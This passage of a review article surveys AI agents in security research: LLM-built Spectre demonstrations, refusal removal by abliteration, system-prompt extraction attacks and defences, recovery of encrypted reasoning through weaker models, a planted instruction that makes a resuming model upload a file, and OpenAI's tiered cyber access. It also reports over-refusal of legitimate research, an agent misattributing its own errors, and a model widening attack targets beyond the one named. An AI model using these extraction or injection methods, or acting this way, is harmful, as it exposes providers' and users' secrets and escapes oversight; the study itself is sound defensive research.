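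A demonstration is also some way from a real attack. The researchers had placed the secret in their own test program, and the model could read the vulnerable part of that program. A real attacker has to find a vulnerable place in someone else's software and get code running on the same machine. Dipta and colleagues argue on similar grounds that uGen helps defenders more than attackers. But they also present it as a tool for people without expertise, and they have published the code and the guides. Someone who could not have written a Spectre demonstration can now start from theirs, so a lack of expertise is less of a barrier.

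### Working out how a chip behaves

To attack or protect an undocumented processor, people first need to know how it guesses ahead and what traces it leaves. In *ProcReverser*, Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to find this out. Separate agents designed experiments, reviewed the plans, wrote the test programs, diagnosed errors and interpreted the measurements. Each task was to determine one property of the chip, such as whether it fetches data before a program requests it.

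The team scored the answers against public designs, earlier measurements and known settings. The agents were right in 65 of 80 attempts (81%) on a commercial processor and 83 of 100 (83%) on a simulated one. A single agent working alone was right in 17.5% of attempts on the commercial processor and 18.0% on the simulated one. Dividing the work among agents raised these rates to 68.8% and 72.0%, although the model generated about four times as much text.

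The remaining gain came from an ordinary program that compared the measurements with the plan before the agents could draw a conclusion. In one task, the agents had planned two measurements but took only one. Without the program, they repeated the incomplete test three times and reached the wrong answer. When the program checked their work, they took the missing measurement and reached the correct answer.

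### Whether the models declined the work

Dipta and colleagues mention refusals only briefly, reporting that some models would not write working attack code and offered an outline instead. They do not name these models, and they did not count the refusals or try to get around them. The three models in their main results produced working attacks when asked for them openly.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lyu and colleagues discuss refusals, but some may have occurred. A team that meets a refusal may try again or switch to another model, and readers would then see only the results that followed.

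The wording of the requests probably affected whether models refused them. In the student competition described earlier, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Lyu's agents sent questions about how a processor behaves that a chip engineer might routinely ask, while Dipta's requested an attack, so refusals were more likely in Dipta's case.

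Other evidence suggests that models of that period seldom refused this kind of work outright. *PentestEval* (2025), which tested language models on the stages of a penetration test, recorded six refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise exploits (0.93%). Its designers reran those six and did not count the refusals as failures, so the failures in its scores came from answers that did not work.

That finding may not carry over to newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused nearly all the advanced requests in OpenAI's own test. A team that repeated the uGen experiment with a current public model might get better code or no code at all.

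### Greater ability or fewer refusals

If agents with a less restricted model find more side channels, the model may be better at finding them, or it may have the same ability and refuse less often.

The existing experiments suggest that ability was a greater limit than safeguards, at least in the models tested. Guides, measurements and checks on their reasoning raised Qwen3-Coder from no working demonstrations to seven in ten, and GLM-5.3-Flash from about 18% correct answers to more than 80%, without any change to either model's safeguards. The failures the teams describe were also technical mistakes.

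Without guides, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to produce one essential component of Spectre in all ten attempts, yet with guides it succeeded more often than the other models. It probably lacked the knowledge, but a model that left out the dangerous part without saying so would produce the same result, and Dipta and colleagues did not test for that.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to give the same model the same side-channel tasks, tools and guides, with and without its safeguards. They would also have to record whether each failure was a refusal, a partial answer or a genuine mistake. None of the three teams did this. Xu's and Dipta's teams each compared different models, which differ in both ability and how readily they comply, and Lyu's team used only one model.

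Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), in *Willing but Unable*, ran the comparison on a simpler task. They asked three sizes of an open-weight coding model to add a common database flaw to safe programs. The aim was to produce training examples for tools that detect such flaws. They then removed most of each model's refusals by abliteration and repeated the requests. The test used 20 longer web applications and 50 short programs, with three attempts at each.

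| Model size | Programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Longer | 0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | Short | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Short | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | Longer | 100% | 0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | Short | 100% | 0% | 96.7% |

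The largest model appeared useless until the team removed its refusals, and then it nearly always succeeded. The smallest model hardly refused, so removing its refusals did not help. It sometimes failed by copying the safe program and adding a comment, or by changing the wrong part. The middle model behaved like the largest one on longer programs, but it could handle short ones without having its refusals removed. Removing refusals therefore made a large difference only where the model could already do the task but was refusing it.

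Much like the smallest model here, the unaided models in uGen could seldom do the side-channel work, so fewer refusals would probably have helped little. With guides and tools, they could do it most of the time, so a refusal would have denied researchers valuable help. The difference between a public model and a less restricted one should therefore grow as models get better at this work.

This is an inference from an easier task. Inserting a specified flaw into a short program is far simpler than getting a Spectre attack to work on an unfamiliar chip. All three coding models were also small. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber would have suited a proper test on side channels, because they differed mainly in which requests they would accept. Such a test would still not measure marginal uplift, because it would include no attempts made without a model.

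### Checking chips and code before release

Chip makers and software companies can use the same agents to look for leaks before a product ships. They own the hardware, have the designs and can authorise the test. Each chip needs its own check, as an example from Lyu and colleagues illustrates. In 2018 the foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was vulnerable to Spectre. Researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on two later commercial RISC-V processors. A repair that works on one chip may also fail on another.

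An engineer could also test a particular piece of code. When Dipta and colleagues gave uGen five vulnerable functions that each required changes to the standard attack, it produced working demonstrations in 40 to 80% of attempts, depending on the function and the model. A working demonstration is strong evidence that the code leaks, and the engineer can rerun it after the repair. Apple could run a search like SCAgent's on each new version of iOS, although the statistical tests would still need recordings from real phones.

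A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a defender wants to know that no attack will work. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time against vulnerable code, five independent attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time, but attempts are not independent when the model lacks a piece of knowledge it needs. On the commercial processor, Lyu's agents got one property wrong in all five attempts, and uGen's single agent attributed its own mistakes to the chip's protections. An engineer who accepted that explanation would ship a vulnerable chip. It helps if the system can report a result as undetermined, as Lyu's agents did for three of the 26 properties on a second commercial chip.

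## Recovering hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

Finding a leak in a processor takes careful measurement and rare expertise. Extracting a prompt takes much less of both, because the attacker only has to send messages to a chatbot and read its answers. The main obstacle is the chatbot's refusals, whereas in the side-channel experiments a refusal by the attacker's own AI assistant could stop the work.

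### What system prompts contain

A system prompt controls much of the behavior that code controls in other software. It tells a general-purpose model what role to play, what rules to follow and how to use tools such as a map or a customer database. A competitor who obtains the prompt can copy the product by giving the same instructions to another model.

Prompts leak because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's messages as a single stream of text. Labels mark who wrote what, but nothing in the model's design makes it follow the developer's instructions over the user's. Companies train their models to do so, but this training can fail on requests unlike those it covered.

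Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, measured how often commercial applications leak their hidden prompts. They chose 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, and asked each one questions already published by security communities, repeating every question ten times. They counted an answer as the real prompt if the developer confirmed it, or if the same content came back at least seven times and two researchers agreed that it was genuine. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms.

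| Content of the leaked prompt | Share of leaking applications |
|---|---|
| The application's tasks and rules | 100% |
| Details of its tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

An API key is a code that lets software use another company's service, often for a fee. The 1.6% comes to about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose prompt contained the key to a map service, so anyone who extracted the prompt could run up charges on the developer's account. Leaked defence rules are even rarer, but an attacker can learn from them when the model will refuse and which requests to avoid.

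### Whether prompts should count as secrets

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) reach the same view from their own tests in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, and recommend that developers keep secrets out of prompts and enforce important rules with ordinary software outside the model.

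If the prompt alone enforces the shop's hidden discount rule, for instance, a customer can get the discount by persuading the assistant to ignore the rule. If the checkout software decides who qualifies, knowing the rule helps the customer much less. An attacker may not need to see the prompt. Serpa and colleagues recount a 2023 case in which a car dealer's chatbot accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe because a customer had told it to agree with everything.

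This advice works well for passwords but less well for the rest of the prompt. A developer can move an API key to a server, but the model has to read its own instructions, and for a small firm those instructions may be most of the product. Yang and colleagues treat them as intellectual property for this reason. Platform companies disagree about how serious a leak is. Alibaba and Baidu classed the team's reports as medium-severity vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's published policy is that model safety problems rarely suit a bug bounty because they are not separate, fixable bugs. xAI has published the prompt for its Grok chatbot.

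The leak rates support OWASP's position. More than four in five applications leak their prompts in response to questions that anyone can find online, so a developer should plan on competitors reading the prompt. Outsiders have already posted the prompts of more than 30 well-known AI products, including the coding tools Cursor and Replit, in public collections. A developer may still want to keep a prompt private, and making extraction harder may delay a copycat.

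### An agent that chooses its own questions

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could extract hidden prompts by itself. They first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own instructions, and it supplied all 6,973 tokens. Claude Code passes parts of a job to subordinate agents, which refused the same request. When the researchers told Claude Code to try a more persuasive strategy, it got the subordinate agents' prompts as well.

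The team then built JustAsk, which gives an agent 28 approaches that people designed in advance. Half are single messages and half are plans for longer conversations. The agent learns which ones to use on each target by scoring them after every attempt:

score = success rate + √(2 ln N ÷ n)

N is the number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used the approach being scored. The second term is a bonus for approaches that the agent has seldom tried. After ten attempts, an approach that has worked in three of its five tries scores 1.56, while one that failed on its only try scores 2.15, so the agent tries the failed one again. The agent only gets better at choosing among fixed approaches, which is a more modest kind of improvement than the paper's term "self-evolving" suggests.

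In January 2026 the team ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models and reported success on all of them. A single request was enough for 33. The other eight, mostly from OpenAI, required a longer conversation.

The 100% success rate needs some care because the researchers usually had no copy of the real prompt to compare. They counted a success when the answers from repeated attempts and different approaches were similar enough. Only Grok supplied the actual text of its prompt. For 68% of the models, the agent obtained little more than a name and general commitments to be helpful, honest and harmless, which a model could produce from its training even without a system prompt. Eleven models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one however the agent asked. A provider is unlikely to have written the wrong developer into a prompt, so consistent answers can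 still be wrong.

Comparisons with known prompts are better evidence. Other people had already recovered Claude Code's prompts by decompiling its software (turning the distributed program back into readable code). JustAsk's version of one subordinate agent's prompt scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the decompiled text, where identical texts score 1. The wording differed, but both allowed the agent to read files and prohibited it from changing them. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the text xAI had published.

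The 0.94 score is at the high end for JustAsk, which scored 0.87 on Google's coding tool Gemini CLI and 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI. The elaborate approaches also helped less than one might expect. In a controlled test on Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request scored 0.80, and the full system scored 0.89 after ten attempts. With only three attempts, the plain request did better.

### Why telling the model to keep quiet rarely works

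Zheng and colleagues also gave four leading models a known prompt and tested two defences. Without a defence, the extracted versions averaged a similarity of 0.719 to the original. A short instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A long instruction describing all the known extraction approaches and how to respond to them lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587, but an attacker could still learn a good deal about the prompt.

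Real products have the same weakness. In Yang and colleagues' survey, about 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions not to disclose them. The exact failure rate of such instructions is unknown, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts of the 136 applications that didn't leak. But even if all 136 had such instructions, about 80% of the applications with them would still have leaked.

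Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside three small open-weight models. As a model produces each word, it gives more weight to some parts of the preceding text than to others, a process called attention. In successful attacks, the models gave less weight to the protective instruction and more to the attacker's request than in failed ones, starting from the first word of the answer. This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that the shift in attention causes the leak.

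They also tested seven existing defences on these models. Defences written in ordinary words kept the application useful but leaked heavily, scoring above 5 on a ten-point scale of how much the attacker learned. The strongest defences replaced the readable prompt with trained numerical values, which cut leakage to between 1 and 2 but made the applications noticeably worse at following their instructions. The team's own method keeps the readable prompt and adds a short trained sequence after the protective instruction to draw attention back to it. It protected about as well as the strongest defences, with usability scores more than 33% higher on average. Installing it requires access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents a model could use it only if its provider offered it.

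### The newest models hold out better

Serpa and colleagues ran the widest test, and their results suggest that training has improved. They gave 363 models a random 16-character code in the system prompt and strict orders to protect it. A researcher then steered an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose Chinese model, as the agent tried to obtain the code.

The agent got the code from 296 models and failed to get it from 50. Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for the test. The 50 that never revealed the code include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Older or cheaper models from the same companies did reveal it, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

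The agent worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59 models to its total. The researcher then directed it at the remaining models, but about 2,700 more conversations produced only one code.

This test covers less than Zheng and colleagues' did, because it counts only an exact copy of the code. A model could keep a string of random characters secret and still describe its instructions to anyone who asks. The newest models' results are therefore somewhat reassuring for a developer with a key in the prompt, but much less useful to one who wants to hide business rules. Serpa and colleagues also note that resisting these attempts does not prove a model secure against others.

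### Why providers encrypt reasoning

Providers conceal a model's reasoning largely because it shows how the model reached its answer, and competitors could train their own models on it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on approximate reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. The small model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. Reasoning can also contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer.

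A model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, but storing that reasoning for every customer would be expensive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google instead send it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next message. The provider then decrypts the block for the model, and the customer never sees the contents.

The cryptographer Matthew Green examined these blocks in a weekend project and found that a customer could move a block from one conversation to another. He described the project in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published in Cryptography Engineering in May 2026, and wrote that it mostly didn't expose an exciting vulnerability. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers he notified did not acknowledge any security implications.

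### Reading a strong model's reasoning through a weaker one

Panfilov and colleagues showed in August that the blocks also worked in other customers' accounts and, in most cases, with other models from the same provider. Companies train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker protection. The team gave blocks from strong models to cheaper ones and got the cheaper models to write out the contents. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider that monitored only that model would have missed the attack.

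The method worked on models from all three companies, though some took more effort than others. One fixed request was enough for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its series, took repeated attempts and different wordings. Claude Fable 5's reasoning was an exception, because none of the other Claude models in the test could use it. So at least one provider could already restrict a reasoning block to the model that wrote it.

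The researchers had no original text to check the recovered reasoning against, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens that providers report and charge for. On 120 programming problems per model, 82% to 89% of the recovered texts were within 5% of the reported length, according to Panfilov and colleagues' shorter account for the security company Snyk. A matching length doesn't prove that every word is right, but a model that was inventing the text would be unlikely to match so often. The recovered reasoning also included real secrets that appeared nowhere else in the conversation, which is further evidence that it wasn't invented.

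### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can study or repeat the work. Many of these logs contain the encrypted blocks, which the developers cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 such sessions from the code-sharing site GitHub and the AI platform Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 items of personal information. About one session in 20 contained something sensitive.

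Some of the personal information belonged to invented people in test data. Real users' sessions contained 704 sensitive items, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords, but 640 of these also appeared in the readable part of the same log. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks, so the users who published them had no way to know they were there. Some users may have removed these items from the visible text before posting it. An agent asked to remove secrets from a log may first list them all in its hidden reasoning.

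Attackers could also use the blocks to pass instructions to someone else's model. In one test, the team planted an instruction in a block within a shared session. When a model resumed the session, it treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking and uploaded a file to an outside server. The user would have seen no sign of this in the visible conversation.

### What the providers fixed

Panfilov and colleagues reported the attacks to the three model providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing. The providers acknowledged the report and tightened their checks, for example by tying each block to the conversation and model that produced it. By August the attacks no longer worked. The team still advises anyone who shared a log containing reasoning blocks to treat any secrets in that session as exposed, and to remove the blocks from future logs before sharing them.

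The repair does not make reasoning fully secret. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so someone may still get that model to reveal it. A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, which would stop people trading blocks but cost more. It could also delete the reasoning after each answer, which some services offer.

Panfilov and colleagues question whether providers should hide reasoning. Hiding it lets a model reason about a dangerous subject without revealing the details to the user. But it also prevents users from checking what the model did with their data, and the summaries that providers offer instead are not always accurate. For one mathematics competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working steadily towards a solution, but the decoded reasoning began with the correct answer, before the model had tried to solve the problem. They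 suggest that providers consider showing the full reasoning of older models, which would let many more people look for such discrepancies while giving competitors less than showing the reasoning of newer models would.

### One weak model can expose the others

In *Just Ask*, the agent had to extract each model's instructions from that model, so success against a poorly protected model didn't expose the prompt of a better protected one. Encrypted reasoning was more exposed because a cheaper model could read what a stronger one had written. Even if a provider trained its best model well to keep its reasoning private, an attacker could extract that reasoning through a less protected model that was able to read the encrypted block.

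Application developers can create the same problem for themselves. A firm that uses a leading model for paying customers and a cheaper one for free users may give both models the same system prompt. An attacker would then sign up for the free version to recover the prompt.

The same concern applies to cyber-permissive models, since a provider might let them exchange reasoning with its other models. Before the August repair, a vetted customer might have been able to use a cyber-permissive model to read a stronger model's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this, and a model that helps with exploits can still refuse to disclose reasoning. Anthropic's rules treat the two separately. But a provider that offers a less restricted model should check what hidden text the model can read as well as which attacks it will help with.

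### Whether researchers need a more permissive model

A cyber-permissive model would probably add little help for an attacker, because the ideas are public, the requests are in everyday language, and anyone can open an account. Yang and colleagues used published questions, Zheng and colleagues began with Claude Code, and Serpa and colleagues ran their agent on a general-purpose model. Panfilov and colleagues assumed an attacker with only ordinary customer access.

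A better assistant might get the secret code from the 50 models that didn't reveal it in Serpa and colleagues' tests. Success would depend more on the assistant's ability to devise new approaches than on its willingness to try them, since their agent was already willing. They used the same attacking model throughout, so their results don't show how much a stronger one would help.

Permission is the harder problem for researchers. Green says in Cryptography Engineering that his project got him certified as an OpenAI "cyber researcher", so people who do this work can get vetted access. But that access does not necessarily permit them to uncover the provider's own hidden reasoning, and no AI company can consent on behalf of the strangers whose passwords turn up in public logs. Panfilov and colleagues handled such passwords in an isolated system and deleted them after counting. Clear rules on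 testing and data handling, along with legal protection, would help work like theirs more than a model that refuses less.

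## OpenAI's tiers of access for verified defenders

OpenAI lets some security researchers use its models for work the models normally refuse. It sets the terms through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, including which version a researcher can get, which systems she may use it on and whether she can apply without an employer. The part of Daybreak that loosens safeguards began in February 2026 as a single scheme for verified users. By the end of November it had two tiers and separate rules for a dozen models.

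### How the programme grew

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to give security professionals tiered access for defensive work. Its models were improving quickly at capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. GPT-5 had succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 76%, according to IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*. OpenAI said it would plan as if future models could support very capable attacks.

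OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February. GPT-5.4-Cyber followed in April, and the website AI Prompt Packs described it as a model for vetted security researchers and government agencies. On 7 May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for people who defend critical infrastructure.

The preview differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it would accept. The full version, released in June, was also more capable, and OpenAI described it as its strongest model yet for finding and helping to repair flaws. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. So for less than two months, researchers could have compared GPT-5.5 with a more permissive version of roughly equal skill.

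On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme in two. Daybreak Blue gives verified users access to general models without the system-level filters. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

In early August OpenAI said it was delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios reported. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the cyber capability level the company calls "Critical". A model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September with exploit creation blocked and promised Daybreak users wider access later, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking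 risks in check* reported. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI also rates as Critical, went to selected Red customers on 5 November.

### Who gets which model

The table gives the rules that OpenAI published at the end of November. "Fewer refusals" still leaves some safeguards in place at every tier.

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
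| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open to customers who already had it, until OpenAI withdraws it from its programming interface in February 2027.

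Blue therefore covers less of OpenAI's range than it did in August. It loosens safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for every member, on Astra and the 6.1 models only for members whose organisation has passed the stricter Red review, and on the 6.2 models for nobody. Independent researchers have no such organisation, and they can't apply for Red themselves. In August OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November only businesses could apply for Red, although some individuals had it as an exception.

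Paying for access doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large security company can probably demonstrate this ability more easily than someone who finds bugs in her spare time.

### One request at three levels

OpenAI's May announcement showed the same request at three levels of access. The user linked to the public notice of the React flaw described earlier and asked for a demonstration exploit with documentation.

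On an ordinary GPT-5.5 account, either a filter flagged the chat or the model declined and offered other help, such as a program that checks which version of the software is installed or rules for spotting attacks in a server's logs. That help is enough for many defenders, since someone who only wants to know which of her servers are out of date doesn't need to attack them to find out.

With Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable server to test it on, so the user could see the attack succeed without touching a production system.

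The user then asked for a test against a live address, using a harmless command that makes a server report its operating system. GPT-5.5 declined even with Trusted Access, but offered to help check systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed and wrote a procedure for attacking the live address. It tried the procedure on the local test server, broke in and retrieved the system's details.

The only break-in OpenAI reported in this example was on a test machine, and the address in the request was a placeholder. But the procedure would have built a list of targets from that address, although the user had named only one target. On a real job, some of those targets could belong to another company. The exchange OpenAI published contains no question from the model about who owned the server.

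In August, OpenAI again changed which requests its models would carry out. One example was a request for a tool that would get past a Mac's password protection and decrypt the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief who has them can often enter an account without its password. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with its filters on or off, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

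In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems among the activities its safeguards would still block for verified users. A red team may need to steal credentials from its own organisation to test whether a criminal could, but allowing this means trusting the customer not to use the same tool for actual theft.

New business customers now send the React request to check that their access works. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a successful result in which the exploit works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one, which is the test a defender would want. According to the guide, a refusal may come from a wrong setting, an old key or a rule against the work, so a customer may need to check several settings before she knows whether OpenAI has forbidden her request.

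### What each control is meant to stop

Anyone can claim to be a defender, so OpenAI first checks who applicants are. Individuals must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak operates, pay for an eligible plan and pass an identity check. Companies go through a business check by Persona, a verification firm, and then OpenAI's own review. These checks make it harder to use the models anonymously or return under a new name after a ban, but they provide little evidence of what an applicant intends to do.

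OpenAI admitted to a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its notice doesn't describe the fault, but the process had probably approved people who needed further checks, since OpenAI responded by removing access. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain why it failed.

A thief who takes over a verified account avoids the identity check, so individuals must protect their accounts with at least one hardware security key. This small device proves the owner's presence at login using a secret that can't be copied off it, so a fake login page can't capture the secret as it could a password. A passkey that synchronises between a phone and a laptop doesn't meet this requirement. The setup also disables passwords and codes sent by text or email.

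OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply with the requirement. It advises them to keep a backup key, because a person who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account. A hardware key does not stop an intruder who already has access to the researcher's computer, or a member who logs in and lets someone else use the account.

Red requires organisations to use single sign-on, which lets employees reach their work services through one company account. When someone leaves, the company can close that account and end their access to Red along with everything else. GPT-6 Cyber also requires, by default, that requests sent by software come from network addresses the customer has listed in advance. OpenAI rejects requests from other addresses even if they carry a valid key, according to its *IP allowlist*, so a key that leaks into a public log is much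 less useful to a stranger. The list doesn't restrict people who sign in through OpenAI's website, and it wouldn't stop an attacker working from inside the company's network.

Approval loosens safeguards only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, must also switch it on before making a request. Without these steps, approving a company's security team could also loosen safeguards for the chatbot on the company's website, giving unvetted visitors access to the permissive model.

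Customers may not share or sell access to Daybreak, or use it in services for outsiders. Without these limits, a verified firm could build Daybreak into its own product, and OpenAI would no longer know who was sending the requests.

OpenAI lets members test a system they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". A firm that sells penetration tests should probably apply instead to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, through which OpenAI lets approved security companies bring these capabilities to their customers.

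OpenAI doesn't explain in its rules why it limits Red to organisations. One likely reason is that a company has contracts and a reputation to lose, and an administrator who can withdraw an employee's access. A criminal could still set up a company or get a job at one, but that takes longer than opening a personal account.

Most of these controls keep people OpenAI hasn't approved from getting access. They do little to stop an approved member who means harm, so OpenAI also needs to see what members do. This is difficult for customers with zero data retention. OpenAI can check each of their requests as it arrives, but its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that this can miss some serious risks. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses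 in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. It also reports that Anthropic deals with the problem by storing data from its strongest models for 30 days.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for such patterns without letting the company read the conversations. The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Projects that send requests to GPT-6 Cyber under zero data retention generally have to use Private Safety Processing.

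Outsiders can't easily judge whether this catches as much as stored records would. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced the system in August, although the company promised a white paper. A person investigating an alert would normally want to read the conversation. With only a signal, OpenAI may have to cut off a legitimate researcher or ask the customer to explain, and a malicious customer could lie.

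The remaining controls apply to the model as well as the user. In August OpenAI began urging Codex users to switch on automatic review, which examines actions that need extra permissions before the agent takes them. With GPT-6 Cyber it added monitoring for signs that the model is breaking rules. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to CyberScoop's reporting in The Vanguard USA.

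### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has published figures on its cyber models' willingness, their skill and how well they stay in scope, all from its own tests.

| Test | Earlier cyber model | Later cyber model |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced security requests completed | 57.3% (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |
| ExploitGym: known flaws turned into working exploits | 32.1% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | 48.5% (GPT-6 Cyber) |
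| Tests in which the model stayed in scope | 94.49% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | 99.93% (GPT-6 Cyber) |

The completion figures mostly reflect whether the model refuses. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of the same requests, so it would nearly always have refused a Blue member who needed this kind of help. GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused more than two in five, and OpenAI says it trained the next model to accept more requests because researchers had complained. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests in the test. It also doesn't compare the completed answers with what a specialist could have written alone, and estimating how much help the model adds would require that comparison.

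A more permissive model can perform worse. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding software flaws and reporting them. OpenAI believes this was partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. When each model had 300 turns, Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench, a test of building a full exploit from a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. A defender who mainly needs to find flaws and explain them to programmers might have been better off in the lower tier.

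ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a controlled environment into an exploit that runs code of the agent's choosing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for the earlier cyber model. This is a real improvement in skill, but about 10 of the 16 points came with the newer general model, Astra, which scored 42.4%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*.

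The test leaves out the work of finding the flaw, and its controlled environment has no security team that might notice the attack and respond. Scores from different months also can't be compared directly, because OpenAI had rebuilt the test by August. Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, higher than the later figure for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, but the successor outperformed it on the new version.

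Another test, RemoteExploitBench, measures both willingness and skill. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, which implies that there were about 20. Astra with Blue refused them all. The difference is large enough to be meaningful despite the small sample, but Astra's score doesn't show how skilled it is, and it might have been able to complete most of the tasks.

OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on real software, the Linux kernel, which is the core of a widely used operating system. The model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had built 166 with the same testing system. Leon reports in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber to Find Vulnerabilities Before Hackers Do* that the campaign cost about $1.2 million in computing, or roughly $1,280 per exploit. Hacking contests such as Pwn2Own often pay much more, $20,000 to $70,000 for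 a single finding, but they pay for flaws that nobody has reported.

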